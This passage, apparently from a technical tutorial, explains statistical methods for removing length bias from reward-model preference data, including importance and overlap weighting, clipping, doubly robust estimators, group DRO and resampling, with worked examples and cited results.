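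The formula also does not account for missing data. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs with the same proportions, only 100 would have a very large gap, and there is a 13% chance that none of them would be opposed. If none were, and the weights were estimated from counts, the effective fraction would be 94%, even though every pair with a very large gap favours the longer response. A developer should therefore count the opposed pairs in each range of d as well as computing n_eff.

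### Bounds on the error of a weighted model

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, showed how the mean squared weight limits what one can conclude from weighted data. Their basic result concerns a single fixed model, a loss between 0 and 1, and known weights no larger than M. With probability at least 1 − δ,

target loss ≤ weighted loss + 2M · log(1/δ) / (3N) + √(2 · E[w²] · log(1/δ) / N).

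The bound applies to the share of pairs that a reward model ranks wrongly, not to the Bradley–Terry loss, which has no upper limit. For the 10,000 pairs above and δ = 0.05, the two added terms are 0.005 and 0.036, so the target error rate could be up to 4.1 percentage points above the weighted one. If every weight were 1, the gap could be up to 2.5 points. The largest weight matters much less than the mean square because the bound divides the largest weight directly by N.

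Choosing the best model from a set adds a term to the bound for the set's size, which makes the bound too loose to be useful for a large neural network. A matching lower bound confirms that the error depends on the mean squared weight. If the set includes a model that is wrong on every example, under mild conditions there is a fixed, though small, probability that some model's weighted loss is off by at least √((E[w²] − 1) / 4N).

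The weights need no upper limit as long as their mean square is finite, but the guarantee then improves more slowly with N. Cortes and colleagues illustrated this with a classifier trained on points from one pair of bell curves and tested on a wider pair. The classifier learned quickly when the training curves were 0.75 times as wide as the test curves, a ratio that kept the mean squared weight finite. At 0.3 times the width, the mean squared weight was infinite, and the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points.

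### Remedies and the bias each one introduces

Several remedies reduce the variance by changing the weights. The table applies them to the example. Its last two columns give the aligned pairs' share of the weight, which should be 50%.

| Weights | Effective fraction | Share of weight on very large gaps | Aligned share, ordinary gaps | Aligned share, very large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% | 60% | 98% |
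| Importance weights | 45% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Clipped at 5 | 91% | 6.3% | 50% | 83% |
| Tempered, square root | 95% | 8.2% | 55% | 88% |
| Trimmed, π above 0.9 dropped | 86% | 0% | 50% | no pairs left |
| Overlap weights | 87% | 0.9% | 50% | 50% |

#### Clipping

Clipping the weights at 5 affects only the 20 heaviest pairs but doubles the effective sample size. However, the longer response still wins 83% of the weighted pairs with a very large gap, so a bias of 1.61 remains in the best margin, compared with 3.89 without weights. A cap of 10 lowers that share to 71%, but it also lowers the effective sample size to 81% of the number of pairs.

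More data reduces the variance but not the bias from a fixed cap, so the cap should rise with the size of the dataset. A million pairs in the same proportions would include 2,000 opposed pairs with a very large gap and have an effective sample size of about 452,000. Clipping would then help little.

In Cortes and colleagues' experiment, clipping the weights did not change performance until it reached the largest 1%, and then performance got worse. They expect clipping to be less useful when large weights are correct than when they come from estimation error. It is hard to tell whether a large weight is correct. In the example, chance alone could easily have produced 16 or 24 opposed pairs instead of 20, giving weights of 31 or 21. *Posterior Predictive Treatment Assignment for Estimating Causal Effects with Limited Overlap* (2017) warns that a cutoff based on estimated propensities can fail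 to separate real imbalance from this kind of error.

Cortes and colleagues had more success with averaging. They sorted the examples by weight, divided them into groups of equal size, and gave each example its group's average weight. The number of groups can range from one, which is the same as no weighting, to one per example, which is full weighting, and cross-validation can choose a number in between. The classifier learned from fewer examples than with full weights.

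#### Tempering

Tempering raises every weight to a power α between 0 and 1. The best margin becomes logit s − α · logit π(d), so α = ½ removes half of the correction everywhere, including at ordinary gaps where the full correction would lose little effective data. Clipping is the better choice for the example. Tempering suits a developer who wants only a partial correction because they suspect that part of the preference for length is legitimate.

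An offset in the loss, as in logit adjustment, can supply the missing half of the correction while the weights keep their effective fraction of 95%. However, Kish's formula then no longer measures all of the uncertainty, because the data still contain only 20 opposed pairs with a very large gap.

#### Trimming

Trimming discards pairs with extreme propensities, typically those outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. In the example, this removes every pair with a very large gap, aligned or opposed. The remaining pairs are balanced, but the reward model can then score pairs with very large gaps only by extrapolating.

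Results can depend heavily on the cutoff. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky compared health spending by White and Hispanic Americans with similar characteristics. The estimated difference was $699 with all the data, $611 after discarding people with propensities outside 0.01 to 0.99, and $1,326 after discarding those outside 0.05 to 0.95. *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap via Polynomial Approximation* (2026) describes a newer method that trims extreme contributions instead of extreme propensities, then corrects for the resulting bias. For preference pairs, a contribution would be the weight times the loss, so a pair with a large weight could stay if the model already ranks it correctly.

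#### Overlap weights

Overlap weighting, which Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky introduced under that name, gives each pair a weight equal to the probability of the opposite label. An aligned pair gets 1 − π and an opposed pair gets π, so no weight exceeds 1. The aligned and opposed pairs in a bin then have the same total weight, π(1 − π) times the number of pairs in the bin, so the labels are balanced at every value of d.

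Overlap weights give the lowest variance of any weights that balance the labels, if the variance of the outcome is constant. In terms of effective fractions, ordinary importance weights give the harmonic mean of the bins' values, which a single low value can greatly reduce. Overlap weights give the arithmetic mean, which is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 7.8% = 87%.

When Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky compared White and Asian Americans using inverse-propensity weights, one woman with a very high body mass index accounted for 33% of the total weight of the 1,446 Asian respondents. The weighting made the two groups less alike. With overlap weights, no respondent accounted for more than 0.09%, and the standard error fell from $735 to $226.

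Overlap weights also give exact balance when the propensities come from logistic regression. For preference pairs, fitting logit π = k · d by maximum likelihood sets the overlap-weighted sum of the length differences, the sum of d · (1 − π(d)), to zero. The weighted average length difference is therefore exactly zero, even if the true relationship is curved. Balance within each range of d still requires a correct curve.

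Two methods from earlier sections are closely related to overlap weights. The weight that Clark and colleagues used, one minus the probability of the correct label, equals the overlap weight when there are two labels. The product of experts gives each pair the same influence as overlap weights do when the reward margin is zero.

Overlap weights change the target distribution. In medicine, they estimate the effect of a treatment on patients who could plausibly have received either option, and *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* (2026) stresses that this can differ from the effect on all patients. For preference pairs, the best margin at each value of d is still logit s − logit π(d), so a perfectly flexible reward model with unlimited data would learn the same rewards. A real model has limited flexibility and data, so overlap weights will make it fit the pairs with ordinary gaps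 better and the others worse.

In the example, pairs with very large gaps fall from 10% of the total weight to 0.9%. Those gaps may matter a great deal later, because they appear in RM-Bench's Hard split and because reinforcement learning can push a language model towards lengths that are rare in the training data. A developer who uses overlap weights should test the reward model separately on large gaps.

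#### Self-normalisation

Self-normalisation divides every weight by the average weight. This leaves the weights' relative sizes, and hence n_eff, unchanged, but it slightly biases the estimate because the average is computed from the same random sample. According to Elvira and colleagues, the bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/N. It is negligible over 10,000 pairs, since the total weight varies by only about 1% from sample to sample, but it matters when a developer normalises within small batches.

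### When there are no opposed pairs

If every pair at some value of d is aligned, overlap fails and no weight can help. This happened with the lists and dates that researchers planted in preference data.

Opposed pairs can be missing because the sample is small or because of how the data were produced. A larger sample solves the first problem, but it won't help if, for example, a filter removed every response under 20 words that beat a long one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that even where both labels occur, separating length from quality requires long and short responses of equal quality.

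The developer can drop the aligned pairs at that value of d, which prevents the model from learning the bias there but also means it learns nothing else from those pairs. The developer can also extrapolate the effect of length from smaller gaps, as a linear length penalty does. Clivio and colleagues list the equivalent choices in causal inference and include a third, calculating only upper and lower bounds on the missing effect. The most reliable solution is to collect new comparisons that pair a short, good response with a long, bad one.

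### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator combines weights with a model that predicts the outcome, and is correct if either of the two is correct. To apply it to preference pairs, let g(d) be a prediction of a pair's loss from its feature difference alone. The estimated loss under the target distribution is

average of ½ · [g(d) + g(−d)] + average of w · [loss − g(d)].

The first average would be enough if the predictions from g were right. The second corrects it with a weighted average of the prediction errors. If the propensities are right, this correction removes any error due to g. Wrong weights don't bias the estimate if g is right, because the prediction errors then average zero at every d.

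The variance can also fall, because the large weights now multiply prediction errors instead of whole losses. Suppose the losses of the 20 heaviest pairs average 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With fixed weights, these pairs add about 0.023 to the standard error of the average loss. Subtracting an accurate prediction of 2 reduces their contribution to 0.006.

Weights estimated from the counts in each bin already achieve this reduction, because they give the opposed pairs in each bin exactly half of its weight, however many there are. A doubly robust estimator can improve on them only by predicting the losses at very large gaps from those at smaller gaps, which again relies on extrapolation. The losses also change with every training update, so the developer would have to keep refitting g.

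Researchers have used doubly robust methods with human feedback, but for other purposes. In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) trained language models on single texts with numerical ratings. They weighted each text by its probability under the new model divided by the probability that a reader was shown it. Crowdsourcing platforms assign texts at random, so the second probability is known and the estimate is unbiased even when the rating model is wrong.

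In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to preference pairs. They estimate how often people would prefer a new language model's responses to those of the reference model that wrote the training data. The estimate is correct if either the model of human preferences or the model of the reference responses is correct, and it does not require the Bradley–Terry formula to hold. They still clip large weights to keep training stable.

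*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested a related method on synthetic data. When only one of the method's two models was correct, it reached an expected reward between 0.8 and 0.95, out of a possible 1. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, a 2026 survey by Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, lists further variants, including one that uses annotators' response times, but concludes that developers still underuse causal methods. In all the methods described here, the propensity concerns which responses appear in the data. Correcting a reward model for length would require the probability of the label given a surface feature, which none of them uses.

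### Large weights in small training batches

Reward models learn from small batches of pairs, so a batch can be much noisier than you would expect from n_eff for the whole dataset. In the example, a batch of 64 has a 12% chance of including at least one of the pairs with a weight of 25. A single such pair holds about 29% of the batch's total weight and reduces the effective batch size to about 10. The other 88% of batches have an effective size of about 60, but they give the model no evidence against the preference for very long responses.

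Dividing by the sum of the weights in each batch makes the steps more even but introduces the bias that Elvira and colleagues describe. A heavy pair increases the divisor, which reduces its own weight from 25 to about 18 on average. Over many batches of 64, the longer response would win about 58% of the weighted pairs that have a very large length gap, rather than 50%. Dividing by the average weight of the whole dataset avoids this bias.

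Many developers also cap the size of each training step to prevent sudden jumps. This cap mostly affects batches with a heavy pair, so it can act as a hidden form of weight clipping. Larger batches reduce both problems. A batch of 1,024 contains two heavy pairs on average, although about 13% of batches that size still contain none.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a deep network early in training but matter less with each pass over the data if the network can fit every training example. Penalising large parameters or using batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units, did not. A large reward model could memorise the 20 opposed pairs, after which even a weight of 25 would have little effect.

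## Objectives that protect the worst-off group of pairs

Propensity weights are set before training and stay fixed. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead divides the pairs into groups and, during training, puts more weight on the group with the highest loss. A reward model that relies on length has a high loss on opposed pairs, so group DRO gives those pairs more weight without needing propensity estimates.

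### Dividing the pairs into strata

A stratum is a group of pairs defined by surface features. For length, the natural strata are aligned pairs, opposed pairs and matched pairs, whose two responses have about the same length. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) counts a response as long only if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner, so pairs below that ratio would be matched. Crossing length with formatting gives nine strata, because the chosen response can have more, less or about the same amount of each feature.

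The strata have to separate pairs that follow the correlation from pairs that go against it. Zhou and colleagues show that group DRO can fail otherwise, because it raises or lowers the weight of a whole group. If a developer grouped pairs by topic, each topic would contain both kinds of pair, and changing its weight would not change their ratio. Zhou and colleagues therefore let the weights vary within each group as well. Strata based only on which response is longer have a milder form of the problem, since they treat small and large gaps in length alike.

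### Minimising the highest stratum loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pairs, so each stratum counts in proportion to its size. If L_g(θ) is the average loss in stratum g for a reward model with parameters θ, group DRO solves

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

An equivalent form gives each stratum a weight q_g, with the weights summing to 1:

min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g · L_g(θ).

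The two agree because the largest weighted average puts all the weight on the worst stratum. The second form is easier to optimise, since the weights can change gradually. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced an algorithm that alternates between the weights and the model. For preference pairs, one step looks like this:

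1. Compute the average loss in each stratum.
2. Multiply each stratum's weight by exp(η × loss), where η sets how fast the weights move.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss.

The table works through the first three steps for a dataset with 63% aligned pairs, with η = 0.5.

| | Aligned pairs | Opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|
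| Share of the data | 63% | 37% |
| Average loss | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Starting weight of the stratum | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| exp(0.5 × loss) | 1.252 | 1.568 |
| New weight of the stratum | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| New weight per pair | 0.70 | 1.50 |

The last row divides each stratum's weight by its share of the data. At the equal starting weights, the same division gives 0.794 and 1.351, which are the propensity weights for this dataset when d records only which response is longer. Group DRO therefore starts from these fixed weights and then moves away from them. After one update, an opposed pair counts 2.13 times as much as an aligned one, up from 1.70.

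The weights change as the model learns. If the next losses were 0.60 for aligned pairs and 0.55 for opposed pairs, the opposed stratum's weight would fall from 0.556 to 0.550. If the losses instead stayed at 0.45 and 0.90 for ten updates, the opposed stratum would hold 90% of the weight. With two strata, the weights settle when the losses are equal or when one stratum has nearly all the weight. Unlike propensity weights, which equalise how often the longer response wins, group DRO equalises the model's loss across strata.

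Group DRO and propensity weighting often lead to similar reward models. In both of the imaginary datasets from earlier, propensity weights lower the longer response's best margin by 0.532. Group DRO lowers it by 0.52 in world A, where raters are biased, and by 0.57 in world B, where they are not. Group DRO is no better than propensity weights at distinguishing a bias from a good reason to prefer longer answers.

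Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex in the model's parameters, some set of fixed weights gives the same model as group DRO. Finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For a neural network, whose loss is not convex, such weights may not exist. Group DRO also beat simple balancing of the groups in their experiments. The difference was clearest on a language task, where accuracy on the worst group was 77.7% with group DRO and 64.8% with balancing.

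### When opposed pairs have noisier labels

A high loss can mean that the model relies on a shortcut, but it can also mean that the labels are wrong. Group DRO treats both cases the same way.

Opposed pairs are likely to have noisier labels even if annotators make mistakes at random, because a pair's stratum depends on its label. Suppose the longer response is truly better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and annotators mislabel 5% of pairs at random. The aligned stratum then has 860 pairs, of which five are mislabelled. The opposed stratum has 140 pairs, of which 45, or 32%, are mislabelled.

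An ideal reward model would ignore length and give the better response in every pair a margin of 2.94, which corresponds to a 95% chance of being chosen. Its loss on opposed pairs would still be about 15 times its loss on aligned pairs. The table shows the best margins under three kinds of training for a model that has access to both quality and which response is longer.

| Training | Margin of the better response, if longer | Margin of the better response, if shorter | Loss on aligned pairs | Loss on opposed pairs |
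|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.94 | 2.94 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Propensity weights | 1.13 | 4.76 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Group DRO | 0.83 | 5.05 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Ordinary training finds the ideal model. Propensity weights add a length penalty, as they do in world B, and group DRO adds a larger one. Group DRO reduces the loss on the mislabelled pairs by making the model less confident in longer responses that really are better, and the loss on aligned pairs rises more than fivefold.

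If the model's design prevented it from penalising length, the two losses could never become equal. The loss on opposed pairs could not fall below 0.63, and at that point the loss on aligned pairs would be only 0.39. The weight on opposed pairs would keep rising towards 1, and the margin of the better response would shrink from 2.94 to 0.75 in every pair.

Training only on opposed pairs can badly harm performance. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) describes DPO training of a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on subsets of UltraFeedback split by length. Training on the subset with longer chosen responses gave a curve similar to training on the full dataset, but performance collapsed when the model was trained on the subset with shorter chosen responses.

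#### Adjusting for group size

Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. Performance on small groups tends to drop most between training and test data, so the added term makes the model fit them more closely. With C = 2, the term adds 0.03 to the loss of a group of 5,400 pairs and 0.45 to the loss of a group of 20. On photographs of birds, the adjustment raised accuracy on the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

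This adjustment helps with overfitting but not with label noise. When the smaller stratum is also the noisier one, it gives that stratum's wrong labels even more weight.

#### Subtracting a baseline loss

Another option is to measure each stratum's loss against the lowest loss a good model could reach there. In the example, the baselines would be 0.07 for aligned pairs and 1.00 for opposed ones. The ideal model's loss would exceed neither baseline, so the weights would stop changing.

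The baselines are hard to estimate. Training a separate model on each group, the usual approach, does not work here because the longer response wins every aligned pair and the shorter one wins every opposed pair. A model trained on either group could reach a loss near zero using length alone, which would make both baselines useless. Having several annotators label the same pairs would be a better way to estimate the noise, provided they do not share a bias towards length.

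#### Regularisation and limits on the weights

Regularisation restricts how closely a model can fit its training data, which can stop the model from memorising mislabelled pairs. However, it does not lower the loss on those pairs, so the objective still gives them extra weight.

In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) offer a more targeted restriction for DPO. For each group, the developer sets ρ, the share of labels that might be wrong, and the method penalises positive margins in proportion to ρ. The best margin is log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or 2.94 if ρ is 5% and 0.75 if ρ is 32%. However, the penalty adds to the group's loss, so a group with a higher ρ gets more weight. Jian and Yang tested noise by flipping labels at random or on the pairs with the largest margins, but did not confine the noise to one group.

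Capping the group weights directly limits the runaway. Zhou and colleagues use a version of group DRO in which no group's weight can exceed its share of the data divided by a constant α. With α = 0.5, no pair can count more than twice its normal amount. In the noisy example, this cap would reduce the length penalty from 2.11 to 0.87. But the cap would also limit the correction in a dataset where the opposed labels were right.

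### Fitting a small stratum without dropping the shortcut

Memorisation weakens group DRO, just as it weakens fixed weights. If a large network follows a shortcut on most examples and memorises the few exceptions, no group has a high training loss for group DRO to reduce.

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this on three datasets. In Waterbirds, the background of a photograph predicts the type of bird, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, gender predicts hair colour, and in MultiNLI, negation words predict that two sentences contradict each other. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group in each dataset.

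| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full training | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, full training | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With full training, all the models fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group, and group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. Stopping early prevented memorisation, so getting some examples right meant getting others wrong. Ordinary training then did poorly on the small groups, while group DRO did better on them and lowered average accuracy by no more than three points. A strong penalty on large parameters had a similar effect on the two image datasets but did not help on MultiNLI.

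More recent evidence is less encouraging when data is scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods on images with few training examples and a very strong spurious correlation. They kept the correlation in the validation data, whereas earlier studies often tuned on validation sets with plenty of minority examples. The minority groups were so small that a network could overfit them and keep the shortcut, and that the validation scores were too unreliable for choosing good settings.

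In Delzer and Bender's comparison, methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and the other standard baseline. The most consistent of these methods added edited copies of training images to break the correlation. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a model that was already biased, so their results are weaker evidence about using it from the start of training.

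Preference data is an easier case as long as the strata are broad. Opposed pairs often make up more than a third of the data, and the reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained were far from memorising their training data. The problem returns with finer strata. In the earlier example, 20 of the 10,000 pairs were opposed pairs with very large gaps, so a validation set of 1,000 would contain about two of them.

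### The cost of many small strata

Finer strata describe the bias better but require more data. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, note that for convex losses, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to m · log m, where m is the number of groups. Going from two strata to nine therefore takes about 14 times as many samples. Under Jian and Yang's bound for their own method, the smallest group must be 16 times larger to halve the error in the model's parameters.

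The examples in a small group may also be unrepresentative. Group DRO allows for changes in how common each group is, but relies on the examples within a group being typical of it. For example, the 20 opposed pairs might, by chance, come mostly from mathematics prompts.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) relax that assumption in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. An ambiguity set is the collection of distributions a method protects against. Their two-level set allows the group proportions to change, as in group DRO, and also allows the examples within each group to move a limited distance in the network's internal representation, with their labels held fixed. The model trains against the worst distribution in the set.

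The limit on movement is ε/√n_g, where ε is a setting, so a stratum of 20 pairs would get about 16 times the allowance of a stratum with 5,400. Jo and colleagues report that their method stayed accurate when the minority examples in the test set differed from those in training, while existing methods failed. But the method cannot make up for kinds of answers missing from the sample, because slightly moving the representation of a mathematics answer does not turn it into that of a cooking recipe.

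### When the strata are unknown

Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, needs no group labels for the training data. It trains a first model, treats the examples that this model gets wrong as a stand-in for the minority group, and gives them more weight when training a second model.

This could work for length, since the pairs that Singhal and colleagues' reward models got confidently wrong were mostly opposed. Mislabelled pairs are a danger here too. In the example with 5% flipped labels, an accurate first model would get exactly the 50 mislabelled pairs wrong, and the second model would train hardest on those.

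If a developer can label a small sample, a classifier can estimate the strata for the rest. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, use the classifier's probabilities instead of assigning each example to one group. If the classifier gives an 80% chance that the chosen response is the warmer one, the pair contributes 0.8 of its loss to the aligned stratum and 0.2 to the opposed one. Ghosal and Li compared worst-group accuracy on two of the image datasets. In the first three rows of the table, each method uses all the group labels available to it, while the methods in the last two rows use labels for only 5% of the validation set.

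| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Probabilistic groups | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Group DRO, with every training example labelled | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Just Train Twice, 5% of validation labels | 76.0% | 82.2% |
| Probabilistic groups, 5% of validation labels | 89.2% | 89.4% |

On CelebA, 988 labelled images were enough to match group DRO, which used more than 180,000. A developer might therefore need human judgements of tone for only about a thousand pairs. The classifier's errors would still distort the strata, as they distort propensity weights.

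### Group robust training on preference data

No one appears to have published a reward model trained using group DRO with groups defined by length or formatting. The closest experiments define the groups differently or train other kinds of model.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-group objective to DPO and a related method, identity preference optimisation (IPO). The groups are kinds of people, such as residents of different countries. Ordinary training fits the majority's preferences, and this method is meant to make the model fit the other groups' preferences too. The algorithm is nearly the same as Sagawa and colleagues', but it corrects for the number of pairs from each group.

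They fine-tuned Gemma 2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. The chosen response was the most popular answer in that country, and the rejected one was another answer picked at random. The robust version of IPO had lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst-off country than ordinary IPO, and smaller gaps between countries. It put more weight on the two countries whose answers the model had predicted worst before preference training.

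In simulations, the robust methods also beat weighting each pair by the inverse of its group's size. The advantage was smaller when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were equally large but had different kinds of responses, inverse-size weights had no effect, but group DRO still helped. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

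Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to the prompt, so the model can give different answers for different countries. This does not work for length, because telling a reward model that a pair is in the opposed stratum would reveal that the shorter response was chosen. The reward model therefore has to find one set of rewards that serves all the strata.

Jian and Yang's experiments show how much the choice of groups matters. They sorted preference pairs into six clusters of similar text and changed the proportions of the clusters at test time. Group reweighting alone raised accuracy on the worst cluster only from 76.2% to 76.8% with a small Qwen model, and left it at 83.4% with a small Llama model. Their full method, which also perturbs the prompts and penalises large margins, reached 81.7% with Qwen. Clusters of similar text do not necessarily separate pairs that follow a shortcut from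 pairs that contradict it.

A developer can also train a robust reward model without defining groups. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes reward models trained on 400,000 pairs to withstand any change in the pairs' weights up to a set limit. The best limit allowed 20% of the total weight to move, and performance fell beyond that. Scores on the RewardBench test improved, especially for reasoning. But this method gives more weight to the pairs with the highest losses, whether they are opposed, difficult or mislabelled.

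Only Ferrara and colleagues measured length directly. They trained language models with DPO on MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgements by 227 identified annotators, and treated each annotator as a group. Before preference training, the smaller of their two main models wrote an average of 289 tokens per answer. Ordinary DPO raised this to 385, and group DRO raised it to 390. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 378 tokens with ordinary DPO and 381 with group DRO. The model also predicted judgements better when the two responses differed in length, and group DRO barely changed the size of this difference.

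This is because the annotators mostly shared the preference for length, so a model that rewards length fits all of them and no annotator's loss stands out. Ferrara and colleagues' own method instead adds a learned length term to the DPO loss, much like the offset in logit adjustment. It removed about half of the lengthening. Grouping pairs into aligned and opposed strata would reveal a shared bias that grouping by annotator misses, because rewarding length lowers the loss in the aligned stratum and raises it in the opposed one.

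## Weighting compared with resampling

A developer can also balance a preference dataset by changing how often each pair appears in training. If aligned pairs are the majority, there are three common ways to do this:

- Subsampling discards aligned pairs at random until the two kinds are equally common.
- Oversampling repeats opposed pairs until the two kinds are equally common.
- Weighted sampling leaves the dataset alone but draws each training batch from it at random, choosing every pair with a probability proportional to its importance weight.

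Sampling each pair with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all weights gives the same expected loss as weighting the pairs. A pair with a weight of 25 then appears 25 times as often as a pair with a weight of 1, instead of counting 25 times as much in the loss.

Subsampling and oversampling have slightly different targets when a developer applies them separately at each size of feature difference. The table shows this for the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, 600 with a small gap in length and 400 with a large one.

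| Method | Pairs with a small gap | Pairs with a large gap | Share with a large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, weighting or weighted sampling | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| Subsampling | 540 | 200 | 27% |
| Oversampling | 660 | 600 | 48% |

Large gaps had 300 aligned pairs and 100 opposed ones, so subsampling discards half of these 400 pairs, and oversampling adds 200 copies of opposed pairs. Every method in the table makes the longer response win half the time at both sizes of gap. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible reward model, they would all lead to the same rewards. With limited data, a model trained on the subsample fits large gaps less well, as does one trained with overlap weights.

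### How much data each method keeps

If a share π of the pairs in a bin is aligned, subsampling keeps a fraction 2 · min(π, 1 − π) of them all. Weighting keeps every pair, but the effective sample size is a fraction 4π(1 − π) of the number of pairs in the bin.

| Aligned pairs | Kept by subsampling | Effective fraction with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 96% |
| 63% | 74% | 93% |
| 80% | 40% | 64% |
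| 98% | 4% | 8% |

Within a bin, weighting and subsampling do equally well when the labels are balanced, but weighting does better by a factor that rises to almost 2 when nearly all pairs are aligned. With 980 aligned pairs and 20 opposed ones, both methods have only 20 examples of the shorter response winning. Weighting still averages over all 980 aligned pairs, whereas subsampling keeps only 20 of them.

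Across a whole dataset, subsampling can instead leave a larger effective sample than weighting. In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, 90% had an ordinary gap in length and a π of 0.6, and 10% had a very large gap and a π of 0.98. Subsampling keeps 72% of these pairs, while unclipped weighting has an effective fraction of 45%.

| Method | Ordinary gaps | Very large gaps | All pairs | Very large gaps' share of the total weight |
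|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling, pairs kept | 7,200 | 40 | 7,240 | 0.6% |
| Importance weights, effective pairs | 8,640 | 78 | 4,520 | 10% |
| Weights with subsampling's target, effective pairs | 8,640 | 78 | 8,710 | 0.6% |

Weighting gives a larger effective sample size than subsampling for both ordinary and very large gaps, but a smaller one in total, because the two methods have different targets. Importance weights keep very large gaps at 10% of the total, so a tenth of the average loss depends on data equivalent to only 78 pairs. Subsampling nearly removes those gaps from the target, which also removes most of the noise.

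A developer can get this benefit without discarding any pairs. In the last row of the table, each aligned pair has a weight equal to its chance of being kept in subsampling, (1 − π)/π, and each opposed pair has a weight of 1. These weights have the same target as subsampling but an effective fraction of 87%, about the same as overlap weights. Drawing a new subsample for every pass over the data would approach the same result after many passes, but would not help a reward model trained for only one pass.

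Oversampling would repeat each of the 20 opposed pairs with a very large gap 49 times, which would raise the share of pairs with very large gaps to 15% of the dataset. The dataset would grow to 12,760 pairs, but its effective size would fall to about 2,600, because copies add no information.

### Why weights make gradient training less stable

Reward models learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each small batch. Weighting and weighted sampling produce the same average step, but the steps vary more with weighting. If aligned and opposed pairs have gradients of equal size, and π is the share of pairs that are aligned, the mean squared step from a single pair is 1/(4π(1 − π)) times as large with weighting as with weighted sampling. That factor is 1.07 when 63% of pairs are aligned and 12.8 when 98% are.

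*Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows how this can lead training to the wrong solution. The paper's model has one parameter, θ, and learns from two groups. Group A's loss is lowest at θ = −1 and flat wherever θ is positive. Group B's loss is lowest at θ = 1 and flat wherever θ is negative. Group B makes up 60% of the population, so θ = 1 is the better solution. But only 10% of the training data comes from group B, so its examples get a weight of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, while group A's get 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44.

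With a learning rate of 0.5 and weighted sampling, 60% of the draws near θ = 1 come from group B, and each one halves the distance to the solution. With weighting, only 10% of the draws come from group B, but each step is six times as long, so it overshoots the solution and ends up twice as far away on the other side. If θ starts at 1.1, successive group B draws move it to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and then −2.2. There, group B's loss is flat, and the small, frequent steps from group A take θ to the worse solution at −1. Near θ = 1, the mean squared distance grows by 30% per draw with weighting and shrinks by 45% with weighted sampling.

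A lower learning rate prevents this failure. The largest stable rate near θ = 1 is 2 with resampling, but with weighting it is 2 divided by the weight, or one third here. A weight of 1.35, as in a dataset with 63% aligned pairs, would hardly matter, but a weight of 25 would require a rate 25 times lower, and the model would learn slowly from the other pairs. In a second example, with V-shaped losses, weighted training moved from the better solution to the worse one even at a learning rate of 0.12.

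An and colleagues also compared the methods on real data, using the optimiser Adam, which adapts its step sizes. In one task, a network predicted which of a bank's customers would open a term deposit. The data included 4,640 customers who did and 36,548 who did not. The network ranked a random customer who opened a deposit above a random customer who did not 92.8% of the time with ordinary training, 93.1% with weighting and 95.2% with oversampling.

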